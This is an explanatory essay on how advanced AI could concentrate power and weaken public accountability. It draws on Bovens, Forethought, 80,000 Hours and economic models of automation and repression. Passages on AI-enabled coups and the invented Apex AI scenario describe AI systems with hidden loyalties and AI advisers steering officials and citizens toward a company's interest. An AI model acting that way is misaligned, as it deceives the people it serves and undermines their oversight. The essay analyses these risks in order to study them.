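# Advanced AI, concentrated power and the public's ability to question it

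## What a public needs in order to question power

Power concentration is a shift of control over important decisions towards a small number of people or organisations. Some researchers and campaigners fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause such a shift and make those decisions harder for everyone else to examine. An organisation that hands much of its work to AI systems needs fewer people to do it, so fewer people know how the organisation reaches its conclusions. If power became concentrated and hidden enough, the public could lose the ability to find out what those in charge were doing, and then the ability to make them act differently. Those in charge might be companies, governments or a mixture of the two, and people who write about the danger disagree about which would be worse.

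Writers disagree about how advanced AI would concentrate power. Some expect ordinary people to lose their bargaining power once states and employers can do without their work. Others worry that a small group could keep its best AI systems to itself and gain control before outsiders notice. A third group thinks the problem already exists in automated systems whose decisions nobody can challenge. By contrast, some writers expect competition to keep power spread out and AI to make scrutiny easier, while others consider the most capable systems so dangerous that secrecy and control by a few people are the lesser evil.

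Most people encounter the problem on a much smaller scale. In the opinion piece *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026), an artist who runs a project for decentralised digital infrastructure, describes choosing which stories to read without knowing why they had appeared on her screen. She was free to choose among them but had hardly any say over who selected them.

### Accountability

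Politicians and companies tend to respond to such worries by promising accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He needed a definition narrow enough to check whether the European Union's institutions were accountable. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor, who holds power, and a forum the actor answers to, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had public bodies in mind, but the definition fits companies equally well, with a regulator or a judge as the forum.

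Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something that often passes for accountability. The actor must be under an obligation, so a company that publishes a safety report only when it chooses to is just providing information (though Bovens allows that the obligation may be informal, or even self-imposed). There must also be a forum that can ask questions, so openness alone does not qualify. Bovens gives the example of school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands, who put their reports online. He saw little evidence that many parents used them to complain or to move their children. Head teachers did increasingly feel obliged to explain themselves, but this fell short of being held to account.

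Scholars have argued over whether the relation needs consequences. Bovens thinks it does, because an official who reports to a forum commits himself to nothing unless a penalty is possible. That seems right. The penalty only has to be possible, and it can be a resignation, a blocked decision or a career ruined by bad publicity as well as a fine. Somebody other than the forum may impose it. For example, an ombudsman who exposes waste usually cannot order anyone to stop, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's report can put pressure on the minister.

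Timing also matters, because on this definition accountability comes after the act. Daly proposes that before a public agency signs a contract for an AI system, it should publish a plain account of what data the system needs, who can use the data and who can suspend the system. The people affected would then get time to question the terms, and the agency would have to say which objections changed the contract. Bovens would call most of this consultation, because it comes before the decision and an agency that does it badly faces no consequences. It is still worth doing, because it would leave a later forum much better informed.

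Bovens writes that one purpose of accountability is to resist executives' tendency to gather power. Accountability serves that purpose if the body that holds executives to account has enough investigative power to uncover abuses, and if the available sanctions are strong enough to deter them. An institution can easily have strong investigative powers but weak sanctions, or the reverse.

### Asking and demanding

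Suppose a bank refuses someone a credit card and says that "the system" made the decision. To question the decision, the applicant must first realise that there is something to question, which she may not if the refusal looks routine. She must also know whom to ask. Bovens calls this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many people handle a policy that an organisation's conduct becomes an "interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". AI adds to the problem because the bank may have bought its software from a supplier, who built it on a model from a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable general AI models of its time), and each can refer her to the next. If she does get an answer, she must also be able to understand it.

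All of that gets her an explanation at best. To get the decision changed, she needs leverage, meaning a way to penalize a power-holder that ignores her. People can do this by voting, striking, withholding taxes or business, suing or leaving. Losing one customer costs a bank almost nothing, while losing ten thousand might cost it a good deal, so this kind of leverage depends on people finding one another and acting together. An enforceable legal right can give one person leverage that would otherwise take a large group. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, provides for explanations of some automated decisions, although lawyers dispute how far that right extends.

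To question power, a public needs to know what the powerful are doing and be able to act on that knowledge. People living under a dictatorship often know what their rulers are doing but can do little about it, while shareholders in a fraudulent company can vote out its directors but don't know they have reason to. Advanced AI could in principle weaken the public's knowledge, its ability to act, or both.

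### Why outsiders cannot see in

A decision or system is opaque when outsiders cannot see or understand how it works. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning systems, which are fitted to data by a computer instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

Three things can keep the public from understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The motive may be commercial. It may also be defensive, because spammers could easily get past a spam filter with published rules. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code. The third is the complexity of the system itself. A trained model is a very large set of numbers that together turn an input into an output, and they do not break down into the sort of steps a person would give as reasons.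 Even an expert with full access to the model may be unable to say why it refused a particular applicant.

Secrecy, illiteracy and complexity each need a different remedy. Disclosure rules address secrecy, but they do not help a public that cannot understand what a company discloses. That public needs teaching, or an auditor or journalist to read the disclosures on its behalf. Complexity can be addressed only through research, or by not using such complex systems where reasons are essential.

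*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who cannot see the reasons for a system's output, which also shows who is to blame. In "shallow" opacity, only the person affected cannot see the reasons. A bank, for example, could find them out but chooses not to. In "standard" opacity, the experts cannot explain the output either. In "deep" opacity, they could not explain it however hard they tried. Müller's example is personal data. Nobody can say what a set of records might reveal once someone combines it with other records or invents a new method of analysis, so nobody can justify a promise that it is anonymous.

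The politically important distinction is between opacity that the power-holder could remove and opacity that nobody can. Much of the opacity in AI is of the first kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, covers 95 notable models from 2025. The developers of 80 of them released no training code, although they have it and could publish it. From outside, the two kinds of opacity look identical. A loan applicant is told "the system decided" whether the bank is hiding its reasons or has none, and a bank with embarrassing reasons has an incentive to claim that the system is too complex to explain. Only someone with access can tell the difference, which is a strong argument for independent inspection even where the general public could not understand the documents.

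Accountability is also still possible when nobody can make a system transparent. People hold loan officers to account even though nobody can see into their brains. Müller points out that people ask for justification up to a point, and ask for more when the stakes are high. A forum can ask the person who chose to use the system how the bank tested it, how often it errs and why it was suitable, and can attach consequences to the answer "we do not know".

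### When a power-holder gives way

A made-up inequality, taken from no study and fitted to no data, helps to show how sight and leverage work together. Let p be the chance that the public notices what a power-holder is doing and coordinates against it. Let L be the cost the public can then impose, and C the cost to the power-holder of conceding. A power-holder that cares only about its own interests concedes when

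p × L > C

Suppose a power-holder that refuses a public demand has a 0.5 chance (p) of losing 20 units (L), while conceding would lose it 4 units (C). Refusing has an expected loss of 10, so the power-holder concedes. If p halves because the power-holder has become better at concealment, the expected loss falls to 5 and it still concedes. The same happens if p stays at 0.5 but L halves because the state or company has less need of people's work. If both halve, the expected loss from refusing is 2.5, which is less than the 4 it would lose by conceding, so the power-holder refuses.

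Someone who studied only secrecy or only bargaining power in this example would find that the public still got what it asked for. Either quantity can fall by almost 60 per cent on its own before the public loses, but it also loses if both fall by 37 per cent. C would rise if AI made control much more valuable, because the power-holder would lose more by giving it up. At C = 12, the power-holder would refuse even if p and L stayed the same.

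Power-holders act on their own estimates of p and L, so the public may get its way without doing anything. Bovens notes that many officials anticipate a bad verdict and adjust their policies beforehand. The head teachers may have been doing something similar, since none of them could rule out a parent reading the report.

The condition's largest omission is probably duty. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a mechanism, in which a forum can call an actor to account, from accountability as a virtue, a quality of officials who conduct themselves well. An official who explains herself out of duty concedes even when p × L is zero, and a working state probably depends on a fair number of such officials. Some rulers also refuse to concede however large p × L is, out of conviction or because they expect prison if they lose office.

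The quantities p and L also affect each other. People join a strike more readily when they think it will hurt, and it hurts more when more of them join, so a fall in either may lower the other. The power-holder can lower p directly by hiding information or spreading confusion. The inequality does not show whether the public's demand is wise.

### Kinds of power and degrees of concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including against the resistance of others. Several things confer that ability. Economic power comes from control over money, goods or machines that other people need. Informational power comes from control over what other people can find out and what they hear. Political power is control over binding public decisions and over the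 police and soldiers who enforce them. (Stead and Hobbs treat military power as a separate kind.)

One kind of power can be used to gain another, which is much of the reason for alarm. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that ranks this among the world's most pressing problems, names three processes that could combine: AI-assisted seizures of institutions, wealth so great that its owners can sway or bypass governments, and epistemic interference. Epistemic interference is the erosion, deliberate or not, of people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interest, which is the same as a fall in p. The profile's experts disagree about which of the three matters most.

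Extreme power concentration goes far beyond inequality or monopoly. Stead and Hobbs define it by three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, the power must severely disempower most people, and the resulting order must sustain itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. 80,000 Hours reserves the term for a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future, and says that even a successful coup in one country would not by itself qualify.

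The world today is unequal, but it is far from the extreme case. By the profile's figures, the three richest men together own about $1 trillion, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But over two billion live in electoral democracies, no country produces more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent of it. Figures for the AI industry therefore cannot show that the extreme case is close, though they can show which organisations would be best placed if it came.

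### How concentrated AI is now

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent, according to Stanford HAI, and universities on their own produced one. OpenAI produced the most (19), followed by Google (12) and Alibaba (11). The research organisation Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or frequent citation, so the list is not a complete count. It is also better evidence that companies dominate universities than that a few companies dominate the rest. The list includes around a dozen firms from several countries, and the lead among the best models changes often.

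Ownership of the world's AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs put the share held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone at over two-thirds. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because together they would leave Meta and Oracle with under 5 per cent between them. Epoch AI's estimate is the safer one to use, because Epoch AI explains its method and acknowledges that its data on chip purchases do not capture every owner.

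AI developers do not always own the computers they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known frontier AI companies, get almost all their computing power from cloud companies that are also their rivals. It estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Anyone who wants to know who controls AI has to look at the developers, the cloud companies and the contracts between them.

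Spending is growing faster than any of these shares. *Follow the CAPEX*, an investor's running tally (Fitzgerald, 2026), puts the expected 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 to $740 billion. The same four spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Not all of this money goes to AI, and heavy spending may reflect fierce competition as much as dominance, but it does make entry more expensive. Matching Amazon's spending would take about $220 billion this year alone.

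The companies do answer to their investors for this money. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that when Alphabet, Google's parent, announced third-quarter earnings and revenue below forecasts in October 2026, along with $51.4 billion of capital spending, its shares lost almost 13 per cent, or about $500 billion, in a day. Investors get accounts every quarter, their analysts question the executives, and they can sell at once if they dislike the answers. This arrangement has every part of Bovens's relation. But the questions are mostly about returns, and the people whom the companies' systems affect have no such regular opportunity to question the executives.

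## The argument that people lose leverage when their work is not needed

Governments need money, officials and soldiers, and so far they have had to get most of them from their own people. Some writers think this need does more than elections or constitutions to make governments listen. If AI systems could do the work instead, governments could safely ignore the people they no longer needed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this case for economies, states and cultures together in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) concentrate on incentives and compare a future AI economy with a country that depends on oil. Bell and Korinek (2024) had already warned in *AI's economic peril to democracy* that inequality driven by AI could harm democracy by strengthening elites and spreading discontent.

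### Why governments have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the historical argument that states had reason to build schools and extend political rights when they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers, and that even dictators have needed people to staff their police. David Duvenaud, a co-author, put it more bluntly on the 80,000 Hours podcast, attributing democracy to competitive pressure rather than moral enlightenment. People can steer a government deliberately, by voting or protesting, but they also influence it because it cannot function without them. This second kind of influence is easy to underrate because every government has been subject to it.

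Employers are in a similar position. Drago and Laine point to Silicon Valley technology companies, which have offered their engineers free meals and laundry service. These perks bring in no money themselves, but they help companies keep engineers who could easily find another job.

If AI systems come to do most of the work, profits from AI would replace wages as the main thing to tax, so a government would have less to gain from an educated and healthy workforce. A government that relies on human police and soldiers also cannot push them too far, because they may refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows it. Autonomous weapons would remove that risk as long as the government controlled them, and AI surveillance could help it stop protests before they start.

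Officials are the other group that AI could replace. Citizens can ask a human official to explain a decision, and a parliamentary committee can summon that official. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI decision-making to become too complex for people to review without help from more AI. In Bovens's terms, the forum would then depend on the same kind of system it was judging. Tom Davidson, a critic of the paper, thinks this is fixable, and in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. That could help a lot if people could choose those systems and had grounds to trust them, but much less if the government or company under review supplied them.

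Elections could continue, with voters still choosing between parties. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. A government that disappointed voters would have less to fear between elections, because strikes, tax refusal and disobedient officials would no longer do it much damage. This would lower L in the condition p × L > C, even though nobody had lost any legal rights.

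People can lose leverage without anyone intending it. A ministry replaces its clerks because software is cheaper. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not, and a country that keeps AI out of its army worries about a neighbour that uses it. Each choice makes sense to the people making it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition eliminates those who limit their use of AI, and that the winners can spend some of their profits lobbying for rules that let them use it more.

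### Who could withhold what

An invented budget shows how leverage would move. Total revenue stays at 100 units, and none of the figures is a forecast.

| Source of revenue | Before | After | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 15 | Workers, by striking or refusing to pay |
| Payments from AI companies | 5 | 60 | A few companies, by moving away, hiding profits or switching off services |
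| Other income | 35 | 25 | Shoppers, property owners and other businesses |

Before the change, a strike by half of all wage-earners would cost the government 30 units while it lasted, and would also stop trains and close hospitals. Afterwards the same strike would cost 7.5 units, and AI systems might keep the trains running. If three AI companies split the 60 units equally, each would pay 20, more than all the country's wage-earners together. These companies could also withhold their services. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines them staging the equivalent of a national strike by cutting a whole country off from systems it relies on. He presents this as part of a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

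The government could also threaten the companies, because a data centre is hard to move and the police can enter it. If the government took the companies over, the 60 units would be its own income and no outsider could withhold them. So the example does not show whether companies or governments would have more power, but wage-earners lose leverage in both cases.

Holding total revenue constant is unrealistic, since AI might make a country much richer. If revenue quadrupled to 400 units in the same proportions, taxes on wages would bring in 60, as they did before, and workers might be no poorer. But a government that lost those 60 units would still have 340. The workers' threat weakens because taxes on their wages make up a smaller share of revenue, which can happen even if their pay doesn't fall.

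Real budgets are still closer to the first column. In 2022, corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, according to Drago and Laine. They put oil's share of state revenue at about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They suggest watching for when ordinary countries' revenue starts to resemble that of resource-rich ones.

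### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes on its people's work. Drago and Laine argue that its rulers have little reason to invest in people beyond what it takes to extract and export the oil, since better schools do not produce more of it. They expect labour-replacing AI to create the same incentives in a stronger form, because AI, unlike oil, does not run out, and because oil states still need people for their armies and ministries.

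Drago and Laine's own examples show that oil money alone doesn't determine how much a government does for its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, explain such differences by whether rulers face a credible threat of revolt, which may lead them to buy people off with public services.

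An autocrat who does not need people's work may still treat them decently if he is afraid of them. Drago and Laine doubt that he would stay afraid for long if he had advanced AI. He could return to repression once the danger had passed, surveillance could identify organisers early, and cheap autonomous drones could make an uprising hopeless. They conclude that escaping the problem probably requires democracy.

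Norway is their example of a democracy that did escape. It saves its oil income in a national fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service and a critical press before anyone found the oil, and Drago and Laine think few countries could match that. The example is also weak because, if oil provides about 30 per cent of revenue, Norway gets most of its money elsewhere and hardly counts as a rentier state. It shows that a democracy can handle a windfall well while it still needs its workers, but no country has yet tried to do so without needing them.

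Another difference is that governments usually own their country's oil, while private companies own most of the leading AI systems. A government that wanted to fund itself from AI would first have to collect the money from those companies, which gives the companies bargaining power.

### Paying people who are no longer needed

Governments could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live comfortably on such payments, but worry that they would become dependent on the government. Governments now rely on citizens for revenue, but if most citizens lived on a basic income, the government could threaten to cut it. A worker dismissed for her politics can look for another employer, while someone who loses the only income available to her has no alternative. Redistribution would solve the economic problem by making people depend on the government's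 good behaviour, just as the government had less reason to behave well.

Basic income payments might also never arrive. Carvalho argues that elites would have no incentive to support a basic income once they could do without workers. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund the payments could fall behind countries that did not.

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, turned the choice between paying people and suppressing them into a formal model. Firms in the model decide how many tasks to hand to machines, and workers decide whether to join a revolt without knowing exactly how strong the regime is. If enough of them join, they take over the income from capital, meaning the machines and other assets that produce things. The chance that the regime survives is

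(1/β) × (labour's share of income ÷ capital's share)

where β measures how tempting workers find the prize. Take β = 3 as an illustration. If labour gets 60 per cent of income and capital 40, the regime has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. If the shares are reversed, its chance drops to 22 per cent. Automation shifts income from labour to capital, so it makes revolt more likely. Each firm ignores its own small contribution to that danger, and together they automate more than the owners of capital would want as a group.

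A government acting for the owners can respond by limiting automation, by paying for public services that workers would lose in a revolt, or by repression. Keeping workers content costs more as automation advances, because the gap to make up keeps growing. Repression costs the same share of output however far automation has gone. Unless the threat of revolt is very weak, the owners eventually do better under repression, and a country that started with redistribution switches to it.

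The same reasoning can bring down a democracy. If R is the cost of repression as a share of output and χ the chance that it fails, then owners with a very large stock of capital prefer a coup when a democracy can tax them at a rate above

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R)

If χ is 5 per cent and R is 65 per cent, a value Acemoglu and colleagues use in one of their illustrations, the threshold is about 67 per cent. If R is instead 20 per cent, the threshold falls to 24 per cent. A democracy with a top tax rate of 40 per cent would be safe from its capital owners in the first case but not in the second. The model treats R as fixed, though its developers note that AI surveillance could lower it.

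The model reaches a conclusion close to Drago and Laine's by a different route. Its workers threaten to revolt but never to strike, and automation makes them more dangerous by widening inequality, whereas Drago and Laine expect ordinary people to become less dangerous. Both views can be right if people get angrier while the state's means of controlling them improve even faster. The model is not evidence that this will happen. Nobody has tested it against data, and it assumes either that the government serves the owners of capital or that the owners are united enough to organise a coup, though real owners are often rivals.

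### Reasons people might keep their leverage

One objection to the disempowerment argument is that votes do not depend on wages. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners, for example, earn no wages and many live on government payments, yet politicians still court them. A model by Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, gives the objection some formal support. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, a system of one person, one vote produces less automation than the market would, while a system of one dollar, one vote may produce too much. Voters who disliked the direction of automation could therefore slow it down.

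But Jacobs and Zamparelli assume that votes decide policy, which is the point in dispute. A pensioner's vote counts because a government that ignored an election would need judges, officials and soldiers to go along with it, and many of them would refuse. The objection is therefore strong as long as people do those jobs. If AI systems did them, elections would be only as secure as the control over those systems. Lobbying might also weaken the influence of votes before then. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint by political scientists, argues that the huge sums invested in AI have given the technology sector a stronger interest in capturing its regulators.

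Human work may also keep its value. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) find that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. In all twelve industrialised economies they studied, labour's share was above the level at which wages would be highest, so a technology that lowered it should raise pay. This is a good response to the claim that automation must make workers poor, but a weaker response to the argument about leverage, as the budget of 400 units showed. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. They also reproduce a simplified projection in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation. Years of rising wages would therefore not refute their argument, which makes it hard to test in time.

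People who earn a small share of a country's income can still have a lot of leverage. If a few hundred electricians kept a country's data centres running, their wages would be a tiny part of national income, but they could stop almost everything. They might not use that power to help anyone else, though. Wanting human workers also doesn't ensure that anyone will pay them. Even if parents always want human teachers, Drago and Laine argue, somebody must still fund the schools, and a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to do so.

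People could also live on capital instead of wages. Davidson points out that if AI systems do the work and earn no wages, all income goes to whoever owns capital, and the owners are human. AI could invest for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax that income at more than 50 per cent and hand out the revenue. He thinks extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from badly behaved AI systems is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power to well-behaved ones.

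Davidson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about who would end up in control. He expects a few owners, executives and officials to gain it, while they fear that even those people will lose it. Anyone outside that group would be in much the same position either way. Davidson says that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and he agrees that governments would lose some of their incentive to look after everyone else. People who own shares would need the government to protect their property, and they would have no wages to fall back on if it stopped. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landowners who had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs during it.

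Davidson's point about time is stronger. People can watch and understand a gradual process as it unfolds, so he would leave much of the work on it until later, when AI can help. The risk is that people would have less leverage by then to demand a remedy. But if they lose it as slowly as he expects, they would still have much of it when the first clear signs of the loss appeared.

Democratic norms may also hold. Officials brought up to respect elections do not stop as soon as it no longer benefits them. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions change slowly, but they think material incentives matter more in the long run. One of their examples is the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and as massed infantry replaced the elite's chariots,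 power spread out and inequality fell. But changes like these could take many generations. If democratic norms outlasted the incentives behind them by even fifty years, people would have a long time to find something to replace those incentives.

### Giving people something to withhold

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue progressively. They also warn that a country that limits AI gives up some of the technology's benefits, so such limits would need international agreement to last. Other writers have made more specific proposals, which differ in how much leverage they would give people.

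In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) want researchers to develop a tax on the use of AI. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies usually bill by the token. At a 10 per cent rate, an AI company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final use, so a business buying AI services to make its own products would not pay it. Because the tax would be collected in the customer's country, a country with no AI companies would still receive money.

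The cloud companies that run the models would enforce the tax. They would first try to check the token count from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and if that also failed, they would inspect the model itself. Models that people run on their own machines remain an unsolved problem. Irwin and colleagues also concede that countries with powerful AI industries could block the tax, and they urge governments to pass it while they still have reasons to. They base part of their case on the claim that most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child mortality.

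A token tax would improve the government's finances more than it would increase anyone's leverage. In the invented budget, it would raise the payments from AI companies, which ordinary people cannot withhold. Limiting the tax to final use would reduce this problem a little, because the government would have some interest in consumers having money to spend on AI services. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a value-added tax on AI services with rebates, but it also calls for people to have leverage comparable to workers' power to withhold their labour.

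Broad ownership might come closer to that aim. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes a proposal for "universal basic capital", which would give every citizen a stake in company shares. Much depends on what citizens could do with that stake. Norway's fund is worth over $300,000 per person, but no Norwegian can sell her part of it or use it to vote against a company's directors, because the state owns the shares. A fund like that leaves people relying on the government. If citizens held and voted the shares themselves, they could question executives and remove them, as investors can now, although millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together. Studies of redistribution can easily miss this difference, because a state fund and personal shares could have the same effects on income and inequality. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative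 AI* (2026), for example, compares policies by those effects, at stages ranging from AI as only a tool to full automation.

People also have information that AI companies want. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that journalists, researchers, artists and others bargain over it as a group. Anyone can copy information at almost no cost, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the profit goes to whoever can collect and process it on a large scale. An AI company would hardly miss one journalist's articles, but an organisation that spoke for most of a country's journalists could demand payment, limits on how the company uses their work, and regular reports on that use. The reports would also help the public see what the company was doing.

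Competition law may be an obstacle, because competitors who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities to state clearly when such groups are legal, and to widen the exemptions if necessary. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, given the AI companies' political influence. They also doubt that freely available models would be enough, since the best models may remain better than the free ones and people need capital to profit from any model.

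Data bargaining is the closest of these proposals to a strike, but it could not take back what AI companies have already collected. A newspaper whose archive an AI company has already used to train a model can bargain only over future articles. Its threat to withhold them works only while the company needs new reporting and cannot get it elsewhere.

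## The argument that secrecy lets a small group gain power unnoticed

Newspapers, workers and voters can withhold their cooperation from the powerful only if they know they have a reason to. Some researchers fear that a small group with the best AI systems could gain decisive power before enough other people knew about it to object. The public might start with plenty of leverage and lose it before using it.

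Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration and defended it in an 80,000 Hours interview, so the agreement between the two organisations partly reflects one person's views. Davidson puts more emphasis on sudden seizures of power, while Hadshar thinks wealth and public confusion matter more than he expects.

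### Exclusive access to the best systems

Large projects have always needed a lot of people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and 80,000 Hours puts Amazon's workforce at 1.5 million. A leader who gave the same work to AI systems would no longer need those people's cooperation, and far fewer people around him could tell a journalist what he was doing.

The argument also depends on one group having much better AI than everyone else, because rival groups with equally good systems could, Forethought argues, keep one another in check. Davidson and his co-authors give several reasons to expect such a gap. Rising costs may drive developers out, the leading company may use AI to extend its lead, or a government may merge the projects for security. Access could also narrow inside each organisation. Managers have good reasons to restrict a system that could help with hacking or weapons,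 but a chief executive or a head of state might insist on an exemption. Once AI systems did the research, most human researchers would no longer need access.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system only inside the organisation that built it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems this way first, and never to release some of them. AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do their job may be worth more in the company's own laboratory than on sale. Keeping it there also stops competitors from examining it.

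A calculation by Stix and colleagues illustrates how much progress secrecy could hide. They start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a year later developers need only a third of the computing power to train an equally good system. If AI systems did the research and raised this rate to nine times a year, the company would triple its efficiency in six months instead of a year, because the square root of 9 is 3.

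Forethought noted in 2025 that companies were already using models internally for months before releasing them. With a six-month delay, a company's private algorithms would be about 1.7 times as efficient as its public ones at the old pace of progress, and 3 times as efficient at the new pace. At the new pace, a parliamentary inquiry that took a year to report would describe algorithms that the company had since made nine times as efficient.

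Stix and colleagues worry that AI systems inside a company could build better AI systems, which would build better ones still, a process often called an intelligence explosion. The company could gain economic and political power without anyone outside noticing, because outsiders can test only the products it releases. Democratic institutions could then break down, gradually or abruptly. Many of the same concerns would remain if a government ran the project.

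This scenario is hypothetical and depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal deployment, which makes it equally hard to support their scenario or rule it out. Some AI laws may already cover internal use, depending on how courts interpret "deploy". A company also has to pay for its computers, and if it stopped selling its best systems, its investors would want to know why and some would probably guess the reason.

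### How power, wealth and confusion feed one another

A seizure of power, the easiest to picture of the three processes that 80,000 Hours describes, need not involve soldiers. In an executive coup, a leader already in office gradually removes the judges, legislators and officials who can restrain him. Davidson gives Venezuela as an example in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. Such struggles involve years of political manoeuvring, and Davidson thinks powerful AI would give a leader a big advantage if the leader could keep anything similar from his opponents. AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, serving one person's interests while appearing to serve the institution that uses them.

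Economic forces, another of the three, include the dependence on AI revenue that Drago and Laine warn about. 80,000 Hours adds a more extreme possibility, in which one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. If a country produced half the world's output and grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would reach 99 per cent of world output in about 20 years. A company growing at the same rate from 1 per cent would need about 40. These growth rates are invented, and the leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading and give up gains from trade. Nobody could hide growth on that scale, so secrecy matters less here than elsewhere in the argument, though people might miss how much political influence the money was buying.

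Someone who seizes control of a government or a leading company can use it to get rich and to control what people hear. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a seizure of power easier to prepare. A public that does not understand what is going on is less likely to stop someone from amassing wealth or seizing power.

80,000 Hours illustrates this argument with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government merges the country's AI projects under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes to block a merger between Apex and another AI company, Paradox. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse if he blocks it.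 Citizens who consult AI advisers, mostly built by Apex or Paradox, get the answer that the merger is in the national interest, and the president's proposal fails.

Apex gains power in this story without a coup. It gets its seats because of its technical lead, the government is reluctant to resist because it needs revenue, and the president cannot tell whether the warning is true because the company he is trying to restrain supplies the advice. The story helps show how these factors might combine, but it leaves out most of what courts, foreign governments and the press would be doing in the meantime.

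### Epistemic interference

Epistemic interference gets the least attention of the three processes, though it most directly affects the public's ability to ask questions. 80,000 Hours divides it into lack of transparency, the speed of AI progress, biased AI advisers, and campaigns of persuasion and manipulation. Some of these require someone to deceive the public, but others could happen unintentionally.

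Lack of transparency stops people from realising that there is anything to ask about. Someone refused a credit card at least knows about the refusal, but nobody can question the use of an AI system they have never heard of. People who want power for themselves have a motive to hide what they are doing. Honest developers may also struggle to describe what their systems can do without giving away sensitive information. Hadshar expects outsiders to find it hard to learn who has the best models, who has the most computing power and what deals the big players are making. Even people who discover a deal may not be able to tell ordinary lobbying from the start of a permanent loss of power.

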